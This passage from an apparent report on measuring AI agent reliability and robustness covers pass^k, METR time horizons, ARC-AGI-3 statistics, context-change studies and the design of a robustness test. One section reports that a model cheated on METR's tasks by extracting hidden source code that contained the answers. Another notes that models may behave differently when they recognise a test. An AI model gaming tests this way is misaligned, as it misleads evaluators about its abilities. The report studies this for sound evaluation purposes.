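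GPT-4o, then a leading model, completed about 61% of the shop tasks on a single try, but its pass^8, the chance of completing a task on all eight tries, was only about 25%. Pass^8 would have been about 2% if every task had been equally hard for it, and 61% if it had always failed the same tasks. So GPT-4o found some tasks harder than others, but its results also varied between tries at the same task. The simulated customer words its requests differently each time, so these repeats include a small change of context.

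Testers can't observe $p_t$ directly. If an agent succeeds in $c$ of $n$ tries at a task, Yao and colleagues estimate its pass^k there as

$$\binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

which is the share of all possible groups of $k$ tries that contain no failure. An agent with five successes in six tries gets 5/15, or 33%, for pass^4. Simply raising 5/6 to the fourth power gives 48%, and that method overstates pass^4 on average.

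*SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts the customer-service tasks to Southeast Asian languages, divides pass^3 by the single-try success rate. It calls this ratio robustness, but because the context is held fixed, the ratio is closer to what this report calls reliability. With four tries instead of three, the ratio would be 0.51 for the erratic system and 1 for the patchy one.

In the most thorough recent study, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic five times on each of 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. They left out the other 24 of the original 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in them. Where a model allowed it, they turned off the deliberate randomness in how it chooses words. The remaining variation came from sources such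 as rounding differences and the load on the provider's servers.

To measure whether an agent gets the same result each time, they use a score equivalent to

$$C=1-\frac{4}{T}\sum_{t}q_t\,(1-q_t)$$

where $q_t$ is the share of the five runs at task $t$ that succeeded. A task scores 1 if all five runs end the same way. With enough runs, the erratic system would score 0.36 and the patchy one 1. A system that fails every task also scores 1, because the formula measures consistency separately from accuracy. Five runs are few, however, and chance agreement inflates the result. An agent that succeeded on every task by a coin toss would score 0.2 on average, where unlimited runs would give it 0.

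Rabanser and colleagues found that this kind of consistency was low in all 15 models. Their overall reliability score also covers how steady an agent's methods and costs are, how well its stated confidence matches its results, and how well it performs when conditions change. That score rose only a little over 24 months of releases, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The gains were moderate on the airline tasks and barely visible on GAIA.

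Some of this depends on how the study was designed. An agent loses points if it always reaches the right answer but takes a different route each time. That variation is a problem for a bank that needs an audit trail but hardly matters in a puzzle game. Smaller models were also often as consistent as larger ones or more so. Rabanser and colleagues attribute this to larger models having more ways to solve a task, but weak models that fail consistently could produce the same pattern. The study used one harness per benchmark and tested no model as recent as Astra. Its results are a good reason to expect inconsistency in a model that succeeds on average, but they are not evidence about Astra itself.

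### How the success bar changes METR's time horizon

The τ-bench tasks take only minutes, and *Beyond pass@1* (2026) sets out to measure how pass^k falls as tasks get longer. For example, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and can't undo a mistake would complete 82% of 20-step tasks but only 13% of 200-step tasks. Real agents notice and repair some of their mistakes, so the actual decline has to be measured.

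METR's time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced, makes task length the unit of measurement. METR's researchers first pay skilled professionals to attempt tasks, mostly in software, and record how long they take. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the rest. An agent attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that predicts its chance of success from the human time. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* specifies that the curve is a logistic regression on the logarithm of that time, which we can write as

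$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a task takes a human, $h$ is the 50% time horizon, meaning the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, and $\beta$ sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the same curve gives an 80% success rate.

A model's time horizon depends heavily on the success rate required. On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about 4 hours 50 minutes in late 2025, a figure that AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) also uses, but its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes. Someone who can accept failure half the time could give it tasks nearly eleven times as long as someone who needs success four times in five. If we extend the same curve to 99%, the horizon is about seven seconds.

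That last figure reflects the curve's limits more than the model's. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result. If a bug made 2% of the tasks impossible, no agent could complete 99% of the full set. METR finds similar trends at 50% and 80% success rates and expects them to continue at higher rates.

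An agent with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length might succeed half the time on every task, or always succeed on half the tasks and always fail on the rest. METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on each task in the mixed third, its pass^4 (the chance of succeeding on all four attempts at a task) would be about 35%, compared with 6% if it succeeded half the time on every task. So GPT-5 was fairly consistent on most individual tasks, but that is reassuring only to a user who can tell in advance which third a new task belongs to.

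This comparison also leaves out people who fail. METR usually measures a task's length by the geometric mean of the times of those who complete it, so a two-hour task is one that took successful professionals two hours. An agent with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on such tasks, but the horizon doesn't measure how often professionals succeed on them.

An average can also hide differences between kinds of work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those taking four to eight. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing code for the systems that serve OpenAI's models. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from company data like these that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overstate what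 agents can do in practice. But METR's tasks are self-contained and have success criteria that a program can check, so much of the gap may come from company tasks being messier rather than from agents being less consistent.

METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks for its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful.

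### What counts as a success

So far a "success" has been a given, but testers have to decide what qualifies. In June, when METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the 50% horizon in three ways:

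| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

METR considers none of these estimates a robust measure of Sol's capabilities. Excluding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the longest tasks, which is why that interval reaches more than a year of continuous work. Counting cheating as failure is right for a customer who wanted the task done as instructed, but it may underestimate what Sol could do, because Sol might have been able to solve some of those tasks honestly.

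Partial credit raises a different problem. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests agents on long office-style workflows that take an average of more than 250 steps, and it gives credit for intermediate progress. According to *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026), there are 108 workflows, with a median human completion time of about 1.6 hours, and the benchmark reports both a partial score and a full-completion score. *RSIAgent* (2026) gives the formulas. If $s_i$ is the share of credit earned on task $i$ of $N$, then

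$$\text{Partial}=\frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}s_i,\qquad \text{Binary}=\frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\{s_i=1\}$$

so the binary score counts only tasks with full credit. The two can be far apart for the same runs, as *Qwen-CUA* (2026) reports for two versions of a computer-use model:

| Model | Full completion | Partial score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-CUA | 18.5% | 48.4% |
| Qwen-CUA-Max | 21.2% | 53.3% |

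Qwen-CUA and its larger Max version differ by less than five points on either measure, but comparing Qwen-CUA's 18.5% on one with Max's 53.3% on the other would make the larger model look almost three times as good. From the table, we can calculate that Qwen-CUA earned an average of 37% of the credit on the tasks it didn't finish. That is useful to a developer looking for progress, but less so to someone who needs a completed expense claim. *RSIAgent* reports results on only 82 of the 108 workflows, so its scores are not directly comparable with results on all of them.

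Partial credit can make an erratic agent look steady. If an agent finishes a workflow on half its tries and stops at 80% on the others, its partial score is always 80% or 100%, but its pass^4 is 6%. RHAE also gives partial credit, since a player who fails the last level of a game keeps the points for the earlier ones.

### Error bars when there are few games

Scores on a small benchmark also depend on which tasks it includes. When METR (2026) released the current version of its task set in January, it acknowledged that the set contained relatively few tasks the newest models couldn't do, so the upper end of the estimate for a strong model's time horizon depends on a handful of tasks. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon.

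In ARC-AGI-3, the number of levels makes the sample look larger than it is. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* repeats the finding that Astra beat the human baseline on 96% of levels. But levels of the same game share rules, so a player who misunderstands a rule on the third level may do badly on all the later ones, and a player who can't finish the third never sees the rest. If $n$ is the number of levels, $m$ the average number per game and $r$ the correlation between results within a game, the levels carry roughly as much information as

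$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\,r}$$

independent ones. The 25 public games have 183 levels, or about 7.3 each. With a correlation of 0.5 (an invented value), they would be worth only 44 independent levels.

Even after this correction, Astra's 96% is far above the roughly 50% that a typical human completer would get. If the semi-private games have about as many levels each as the public ones, they have about 400 in total. Treating these levels as independent gives a margin of error of about 2 points, and a correlation of 0.5 doubles it to about 4.

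Astra's lead over the average participant in the Standard harness is less secure. The widest possible margin for its 62.7% comes from supposing that it scored either 0 or 100% on each game. The standard error over 55 games would then be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.627\times0.373}{55}}\approx0.065$$

which gives a 95% interval from about 50% to 75%. The human average of 48% is uncertain too, because it comes from 25 games. If people's average score varied between games with a standard deviation of 20 points, its standard error would be 4 points. Astra leads by 14.7 points, and the combined margin of error is about 15. So the lead is plausible, especially if people score lower on the private games, but it could be an accident of which games were in each set. In the Provider Adapter the lead is about 50 points, far beyond any such margin.

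These intervals apply to claims about games of this kind in general. For a claim about only these 55 games, the choice of games adds no uncertainty, but the luck of a single run and the choice of human players still add some.

A better analysis would resample the data using the bootstrap. The analyst draws 55 games at random from the 55, allowing repeats and keeping all levels of a game together. Within each game, the analyst also draws from the model's repeated runs, if there are any. The analyst then draws human participants at random, again with repeats, keeping each person's games together because a strong player tends to do well in several. The analyst recalculates the human baseline and the difference between the model and people, and repeats the process several thousand times. If the middle 95% of the differences excludes zero, the gap is unlikely to be due to chance in the choice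 of games and people. Each comparison uses the same games for the model and people, so a difference in game difficulty isn't mistaken for a difference in ability.

Resampling people matters most on late levels, which few people finish. In the earlier invented example, four people completed the last level of a game in 20, 30, 40 and 90 actions, so the baseline was 40. If we randomly draw four people from those four, allowing repeats, the baseline rises to 90 about a quarter of the time and falls to 30 or less just under a third of the time. A model that took 40 actions would score the maximum of 115% if the baseline were 90, but at most 56% if it were 30 or less. Only ARC Prize could carry out the full analysis, because only it can match playthroughs to players.

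Running each task more times reduces the uncertainty caused by variation between runs, but it doesn't make up for having too few tasks. *VitaBench* (2025), a benchmark of everyday services, ran its tasks 32 times and checked how close the average of fewer runs came to the 32-run average. This shows how many runs a stable score needs on those tasks. A patchy system always passes some tasks and always fails others, so a second run repeats the first exactly, and only new tasks add information about its average.

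Four more ARC-AGI-3 runs of each of Astra's headline configurations would cost about $180,000 at September's prices. Reliability can be checked with a smaller sample. Playing ten randomly chosen games four more times each in the Standard harness would cost about $19,000 and show whether Astra fails the same games every time.

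## What happens to performance when the context changes

Replaying the same games in the same harness would show how reliable Astra is, but not how well it performs when the games look different or when someone asks a new question about the same rules. Besides changing the harness, researchers have renamed the symbols in a puzzle, replaced text with pictures, and checked whether a player can use a rule it has found for a different purpose. Most of this work uses static puzzles, and much of it doesn't test people under the same change.

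### Renamed symbols

Early studies of this kind used letter-string analogies, such as "if abc becomes abd, what does ijk become?" In 2023, Webb and colleagues found that GPT-3 solved these about as accurately as people. Others, including Lewis and Mitchell, then varied the problems. A tester could, for instance, ask the same question using an alphabet with the letters in a different order. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) reviews this work and reports that GPT-3 and GPT-4 were not robust to variations that left people's performance unchanged.

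Beger and colleagues found a similar weakness in GPT-5.2, a newer model than GPT-3 and GPT-4. They took the text version of ARC puzzles and replaced the digits that stand for colours with arbitrary symbols, so that 0 became an exclamation mark and 1 a question mark, and changed nothing else. Averaged over two runs, GPT-5.2's score fell from 79% to 65% on the public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, and from 23% to 15% on those of ARC-AGI-2. Runs with the same symbols differed by less than four points, so the drops are unlikely to be due to chance.

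Beger and colleagues call this experiment preliminary, and it covers one model at medium reasoning effort. They suspect that training on ARC puzzles has fitted the model to the digits. Alternatively, the symbols may be harder to read. Either way, the score depended on a detail the designers meant to be arbitrary. People took no equivalent test. They see coloured squares, so the closest change would be a new set of colours.

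### Right answers from unintended rules

Representing colours as digits can also help a model in a way the designers didn't intend, because it gives the colours an order. In one puzzle, the input is a strip of coloured cells and the answer is the colour in the middle. One person gave exactly that rule. Claude Sonnet 4 proposed finding the numbers that occur least often, sorting them, and returning the second smallest. Its rule fits the examples and happens to give the right answer, but it would usually fail if the colours were numbered differently.

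To find out how common such rules are, Beger and colleagues gave three models from 2025 the 480 tasks of ConceptARC. These are ARC-style puzzles about simple concepts like "inside and outside", designed to be easy for people. The models had to produce the output grid and state their rule. The researchers judged whether each rule captured the intended idea, fitted the examples in some other way, or was wrong. For comparison, they used unpublished data from an earlier study in which online participants solved the same tasks.

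With Python available, OpenAI's o3 got 75.6% of the grids right, slightly more than people, who got 73%. But about 27% of o3's right answers came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7% of people's. (The share was also about 27% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and about 19% for Claude Sonnet 4.)

The comparison is inexact because about 19% of the rules people gave for right answers could not be classified. If we count only right answers with intended rules, o3 drops to about 55% and people to between 54% and 68%, depending on what the unclassified rules were. So people were probably ahead, but perhaps only slightly. People also worked from pictures, while the models worked from digits. People given the digits might have taken some of the same shortcuts, but Beger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested this.

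The output grids matched the stated rules in over 90% of the cases the researchers checked, which is good but indirect evidence that the models used those rules to reach their answers. An unintended rule that fits every example isn't a mistake, since the puzzle doesn't rule it out. But it matters for robustness, because we can expect the model to fail wherever the incidental feature it relies on changes and the intended one doesn't.

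### From text to pictures

A much larger change is to show the model a picture of the grid instead of rows of digits. Mitchell (2023), in *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks*, reported that GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, did substantially worse on ConceptARC than the text-only version. Two years later the gap was still enormous. These are the shares of ConceptARC grids that Beger and colleagues marked as correct, all at medium reasoning effort:

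| | Text | Pictures | Text, with Python | Pictures, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1% | 5.6% | 75.6% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 4.2% | 60.4% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2% | 5.2% | 55.0% | 6.9% |
| People | not tested | 73.0% | not tested | not tested |

Much of the models' trouble in the second column was with reading the images, so those scores alone don't show that the models are incapable of abstract reasoning. The models often got the size of the grid wrong, and Python helped because it let them analyse the image with computer-vision software. With Python, Gemini stated the intended rule for 23.5% of the picture tasks but produced the right grid for only 5.8%. For o3 the figures were 40.0% and 29.2%. Accuracy therefore understated how often the models had found the intended rule with pictures, whereas it overstated this with text.

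People saw only the pictures, so we don't know how far their scores would drop if they were given the text instead. Most people would probably struggle to see a hollow square in thirty rows of digits. The models' text scores and the human picture scores may therefore both be close to the best each group can do. That makes it reasonable to compare ability using these scores, but they don't show which group is more robust to a change of format.

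### More grids and other questions about the same rule

Someone who has understood a rule should be able to apply it again. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles on the ConceptARC themes, each with three examples and ten test grids. They tested only open-weight models. The best, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the test grids right. It solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%.

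If the model had had an independent 63.5% chance of solving each grid, it would have solved all ten in about 1% of puzzles, so it understood some puzzles much better than others. But in about 70% of puzzles, it solved some grids and missed others. It may have found a rule that covers only some cases, or found the right rule and made mistakes applying it. Faulty puzzles probably explain little of this, because the researchers reviewed every puzzle by hand, and in 69% of them at least one of the models solved each of the ten grids.

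Mondorf and colleagues report no human results for the new puzzles. People also make slips when they fill in grids by hand, so their score for all ten would be lower than their score for one, though it is hard to guess by how much.

The models also did worse on the new puzzles than on the original ones, which have been public since 2023. Across the eight language models, the average fell from 54% to 31%. Training on the old puzzles could explain part of the drop. The new puzzles may also be harder. For example, those about counting show the count as stripes laid over the input grid.

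Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, changed the question instead of the grid. For each of the 400 ARC-AGI-1 training puzzles, a model had to do five things with the rule:

- write a program that carries it out
- judge whether five pairs of grids follow it
- make up a new pair that follows it
- repair a pair that breaks it
- work backwards from an output grid to a possible input

The five models, which included GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, scored between 63% and 89% on the standard version of the puzzles. They passed all five of the other tests on only 21% to 58% of the puzzles. The ranking also changed. Kimi K2.5 was 24 points behind Opus 4.6 on the standard puzzles but about level with it on the five tests.

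Much of the apparent lack of robustness in these drops is ordinary unreliability. A model with an independent 87% chance of passing each of five tests would pass all five only half the time, even if changing the question made no difference. To separate the two effects, Beger and colleagues retested GPT-5.4 on 20 puzzles where it had previously passed every test. It failed at least once in 25.5% of trials with five different tests, and in 20.2% of trials with the same test repeated five times. For these puzzles, repetition alone would have revealed most of the failures, and changing the question added about five percentage points.

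The results on new puzzles are harder to dismiss. On 50 handmade puzzles, the models passed all five tests only 1% to 8% of the time. But most of the models ran at low reasoning effort, and there is no proper human baseline. The researchers tried each puzzle on two or three members of their own team and kept it if at least one solved it in the standard format, but nobody measured how often people pass the five tests.

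### Pictures instead of text in interactive games

ARC Prize's participants saw coloured cells on a screen, while its harness gave models the same frames as text. *VISTA* tests what happens when the model also gets pictures. Starting from the official harness, its developers changed one thing at a time and ran GPT-5.6 Sol on the 25 public games after each step:

| Harness | Sol's score (%) |
|---|---|
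| Official harness with text grids | 13.33 |
| Pictures instead of text | 47.32 |
| Higher limits on actions and time | 51.66 |
| A continuous conversation, with summaries of old history | 65.82 |
| Two files of notes, and advice to build a model of the game | 70.05 |
| A store of all past frames, which the model can reopen and enlarge | 94.10 |
| Exact colour values for chosen pixels | 99.00 |

The pictures made the biggest difference of any step, 34 points. For o3 on ConceptARC, the same kind of change had been a disaster.

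Sol apparently doesn't need pictures to do well, though. When the developers put text grids back into the finished harness, the score stayed about the same, although the model took slightly more actions and used 71.9 million tokens per game instead of 30.7 million. So pictures help a great deal in the bare harness but hardly at all in the full one. This is likely because a frame takes about 4,000 tokens as text and about 308 as a picture, so a model that sees pictures can fit far more of the game in its context. The full harness stores every frame anyway, which would make the saving less important. If this is right, much of the apparent effect of format was an effect of memory, and a tester who had tried pictures in only one harness would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

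The finished harness never writes a program to simulate the game, unlike Schema, Tycho and most of the other systems with near-perfect scores. The model looks at the frames, reasons in words, and goes back to old frames when it needs them. When the board reset in one game, the model reopened four frames from the previous 22 turns to piece the map together. This suggests that models can solve these games without turning them into code.

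In a further experiment, the developers changed only the games' appearance, rendering them in 3D, and Sol's score fell from 99.00% to 84.12%. Sol used 20,640 actions, about 20% more than the human baseline's total for the ordinary version. That is a moderate drop for a big visual change, but we can't say how it compares with people, because the developers didn't test people on the 3D games. People might lose some efficiency as well, or none, since they are used to seeing in three dimensions. Halving the picture's resolution made almost no difference, and the score dropped only when each cell shrank to two pixels across.

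All of these results come from public games that were available before Sol's release, and *VISTA* acknowledges that the games may have been in the training data. Familiarity with the games would raise the scores in every row of the table, so it casts more doubt on the 99% score than on the differences between rows.

### Moving to other kinds of games

ARC-AGI-3 games share one format, so success on them may not carry over to other kinds of games. *AI GameStore* tests this with 100 short games adapted from popular titles on the Apple App Store and Steam. Each of 106 people recruited online played ten games for two minutes apiece. Seven models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, played the same games. Because models respond too slowly for real-time play, the game paused every second while the model chose its key presses for the next second.

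The best model scored about 8% of the human median. This average is a geometric mean, so very low scores pull it down sharply. The researchers set the human median at 100 in each game and counted any score below 1 as 1. A model that scored 1 in 35 games and 25 in the other 65 would average about 8, although its ordinary average would be nearly 17. The actual results were similar. The models got almost nowhere in 30% to 40% of the games and reached 10% to 30% of the human level in most of the others. Slow reactions don't seem to be the main cause, since the models did about as badly in games that need little timing or coordination.

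The models also took 12 to 18 times as long as people. They performed much worse even though pausing the game gave them thinking time that people didn't have.

That was true of models from 2025. An early sign of change came from a check on the ten public games, where Opus 4.6 in Claude Code scored 12.5 and Opus 4.5 in the standard harness scored 5.9. Both the model and the harness differed, so we can't tell which helped. *VISTA* later reported that Sol beat the human median on the same ten games and did much better than it did in a minimal harness. Sol also beat novice human players on GameWorld, a set of 170 tasks in 34 browser games. Neither result needed a game-specific harness.

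This is a large change in less than a year, but ten games are a small sample. In the original study, the 95% interval for GPT-5.2 on these ten games ran from 2.7 to 16.2. A model can also average above 100 by scoring several times the human median on a few games, even if it scores below the median on others. The 90 private games would be a much better test.

DiG-bench is further from ARC-AGI-3, since its games consist of short strings of letters, numbers and symbols. The strongest model its makers tried won 71.4% of the games, but only 40% in the two hardest tiers. At least one person had solved each game on a first attempt, which is again a panel standard. *Schema* reports that Astra at maximum effort won two thirds of the public games in those two tiers in a basic harness and all of them in the Schema harness. The makers' figures cover a different set of games, so the improvement over them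 is only approximate.

Another way to change the context is to set the task only after the player has learned the environment. Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) built AutumnBench to do this, and describe it in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*. They compare the skill to knowing your own kitchen. Someone who cooks there regularly can judge how the food in a covered pot is cooking, notice if the knives have moved to another drawer, and plan a whole meal.

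AutumnBench has 43 small grid worlds. The player explores one for as long as they like, with no goal or score, and can reset it to try things out. They know what type of test will follow but not its details. The three types are filling in hidden parts of a scene, spotting the moment when the world's rules change, and planning a series of actions that reaches a given arrangement. Details that a player of ARC-AGI-3 could ignore because they don't help to win the level may matter in these tests.

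Warrier and colleagues tested 517 people and five frontier models on the resulting 129 tasks, and people did much better. This is one of the few studies in which people and models faced the same switch from one task to another. The researchers attribute the gap to how the models explored and how they revised their beliefs. The interface could also have contributed, because AutumnBench is graphical for people and text-based for models. The models date from 2025, before the sharp rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores, so their results are weak evidence about how Sol, Opus 5 or Astra would perform.

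### People depend on framing too

People can also fail a problem in one form and solve it in another. The best-known case is the psychologist Peter Wason's card puzzle. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Which cards must you turn over to check the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other? The answer is E and 7, because only a card with a vowel and an odd number would break the rule, but most people choose E and 4, or E alone.

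In 1982, Richard Griggs and James Cox set the puzzle in a bar. The cards now showed what four people were drinking or how old they were, and the rule was that anyone drinking beer had to be over 19. Nearly three quarters of their students solved this version, and none solved the abstract one, which has the same logic.

We don't usually say that the students had never understood the problem, though many people would say so of a model that went from 73% to zero after a change of wording. It is more natural to conclude that people reason well about some subjects and badly about others, and the same may be true of models. So a drop in a model's score after a change of context counts against it in a comparison with people only if people hold up better under the same change. The letter-string studies showed that people did, but the symbol swap, the ten-grid puzzles and the 3D games don't show this.

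Framing may also matter for ARC-AGI-3. If people solve abstract problems less well than familiar ones, as with Wason's cards, the lack of recognisable objects may make the games harder for them. A version with objects that look like doors, keys and guards might raise the human scores considerably.

### Which weaknesses have shrunk

The clearest improvement is in handling pictures. GPT-4V did worse with pictures than with text in 2023, o3's performance with pictures nearly collapsed in 2025, and Sol did at least as well with pictures as with text in 2026. These results come from different tasks and harnesses, so running Sol on the ConceptARC pictures would be a fairer test of the trend. But the two Opus models show a similar trend on Witness, where the raw grid hurt only the older model's performance. Switching to other kinds of games also seems to hurt the newest models less than it hurt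 earlier ones, at least in a good harness.

Even Astra's performance still depends on its harness, the software around the model. The newer models can do more, but whether they do it depends heavily on what the harness stores.

It's harder to say whether models now apply a rule more consistently once they have found it. The tests that show the weakness most clearly used models from before the summer of 2026, often at low effort. Astra's scores in the Provider Adapter suggest some progress, since later levels reuse earlier rules. But Astra could be good at reusing a rule without being good at stating it, spotting violations of it or working backwards from a result.

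The evidence on unintended rules is even older, since the 27% figure comes from o3. A model that no longer relies on the digits should perform almost as well when symbols replace them. GPT-5.2 failed that test. Repeating it on Sol, Opus 5 or Astra would only require replacing the ten digits with symbols in a public set of puzzles.

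## Designing a test of robustness across contexts

Most of the studies that varied the context changed one thing at a time and did not test people. A new test can avoid both problems. Suppose a tester has 20 new grid games and can run a model 360 times. One of the games is called Pairs (the game and its results are invented for this example). The player, who is told none of the rules, moves a square around a grid and pushes coloured blocks. Two blocks of the same colour vanish when they touch, and the exit opens once all the blocks are gone.

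### State what the result should cover

The tester has to define the claim first, because it determines which changes in context count. Here the claim is that the model plays unfamiliar grid games better than the average adult playing them for the first time, however the games look and in any general-purpose harness. The claim doesn't cover real-time games or games that involve reading.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), official guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, also recommends that evaluators decide why they are testing, define precisely what they want to measure, and list what they leave out before the first run. The Network, which brings together nine countries and the European Union, excludes tests of agents from the document's scope but notes that many of its practices apply to them too. A draft from the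 US standards institute NIST, which it describes in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, covers agents directly.

A claim about these 20 games is also different from a claim about all games like them. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* calls accuracy on the tested items benchmark accuracy, and accuracy across all similar items generalized accuracy. Testers rarely say whether their claims about contexts cover only the ones they tested or all contexts like them.

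The tester must also decide whether the claim is about the model alone or the model together with its harness. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) estimated what share of the variation in scores on nine agent benchmarks reflects lasting differences between the things being ranked. The share was 0.94 to 0.99 for fixed combinations of model and harness, but only 0.15 to 0.84 for the models themselves. A leaderboard can therefore help a buyer choose a product even if it is a poor guide to which model is better.

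### Choose what to vary

The main features a test could vary are the display, action names, prompt wording, irrelevant objects, memory, tools, the length of the history, and signs that the task is a test. Six contexts can cover most of these.

| Context | What the player gets |
|---|---|
| A | Coloured picture, keys named by direction, full memory of earlier moves |
| B | As A, with new colours and shapes and a reworded prompt |
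| C | As A, with arbitrary names for the keys |
| D | As A, with grey dots on the grid that do nothing |
| E | As A, after a long record of an unrelated game and a notice that this is a test |
| F | As A, but only the player's own notes survive from one move to the next |

Context C resembles renaming a tool's parameters or reordering the fields in a database record, changes that Rabanser and colleagues recommend for office-type agents. They keep these changes separate from faults, such as a tool that stops responding. The tester should do the same here, since a version of Pairs in which keys sometimes fail is a different game.

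Tools stay the same in all six contexts, because adding a code interpreter would change which abilities the test measures. The effect of different tools belongs in a separate comparison. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) similarly requires prompt variants to keep the task, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring the same. But it also counts different harnesses as prompt variants, which seems too broad when one harness supplies tools that the other lacks.

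Context E includes a test notice because models may behave differently when they recognise an evaluation. The International Network warns that a model may recognise one without saying so. An unexplained grid game probably looks like a test anyway, so the tester can measure the effect of an explicit notice but can't rule out that models recognise the test without one.

Contexts B and E each change two things. If the score drops in E, the tester will have to run the long history and the notice separately to learn which caused it. But testing one factor at a time can miss effects that appear only when factors are combined. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) makes this point about agents in general, and in *VISTA* the benefit of pictures depended on the rest of the harness.

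### Check that the problem stays the same

Two versions of a game pose the same problem if their states and actions match one for one, matching actions lead to matching states, and the winning states match. New colours and renamed keys always meet these conditions. For other changes, the tester can map each level as a network of states and moves, as ARC Prize already does, and compare the two versions' networks.

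For levels too large to map, the tester can use a reference solver, a program that knows the rules and finds the shortest solution. If level 3 of Pairs takes 24 moves in both context A and context D, the dots probably haven't made it harder. If it takes 31 in context D, a dot is blocking a path and has made the level harder.

The solver knows the rules but a new player doesn't, so grey dots that leave the solution unchanged still give the player more to investigate. Suppose one type of object solves the level and the player tests the types in random order. With $n$ types, finding the right one takes $(n+1)/2$ tests on average, which is 2.5 for four types and 4.5 for eight. A second reference program can measure this extra work. It starts with a fixed list of possible rules, eliminates those that contradict the results of its actions, and counts the actions it needs to find the correct rule.

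The other check is to try the changes on people, because some changes that don't affect a program make the task harder for a person. For example, if the tester rotates the picture by 90 degrees but leaves the keys alone, pressing "up" moves the square sideways. Both reference programs would perform exactly as before, but most people would do worse.

To find such changes, the tester assigns people at random to the old or the new version and compares their scores. The difference can be treated as negligible if its whole confidence interval lies within a limit set in advance, say 10 points in either direction. Finding no significant difference isn't enough, since a small study can miss a large effect. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 40 points, about 120 attempts at each version are needed just to get the margin of error down to 10 points.

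If a change doesn't affect the scores of people or the reference programs, a drop in the model's score is good evidence that the model lacks robustness. If people also do worse, the change can stay in the test, but the tester should compare the model's drop with theirs.

### Give each person a game only once

The test uses a fully crossed design, in which the model plays every game in every context. It plays each combination three times, starting each run with no memory of earlier ones. The tester has to clear any memory that the harness keeps between runs, or the later runs will not be first encounters.

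People can't be reset, so someone who has solved Pairs in context A already knows that matching blocks vanish, and would do well in context D however distracting the dots were. Each person therefore plays a given game in only one context. For example, one person plays Pairs in A and the next game in B, while another plays Pairs in B and the next game in C. Everyone still plays in every context, so differences in skill between people don't distort the comparison. The tester should also shuffle the order, since people get used to the format.

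Nobody can erase a person's memory after each move, so context F has no human version and people would play in only the other five. With ten people for each game in each context, the test needs 1,000 human attempts, or 200 people who play five games each. At ARC Prize's lowest session fee of $115, their sessions would cost $23,000 before bonuses. The model's 360 runs would cost about $123,000 if each cost as much as Astra's average game in the Provider Adapter.

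Repeated runs help testers distinguish a context's effect on a particular task from random error. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026), a study of automated essay scoring, had only one score for each combination of conditions, so it couldn't separate the most specific interaction from random error. Similarly, if the model fails Pairs in context D on a single run, a tester can't tell whether the dots or chance caused the failure. Telling these apart takes at least two runs, and three give a better estimate.

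### Keep some contexts secret and tune every model equally

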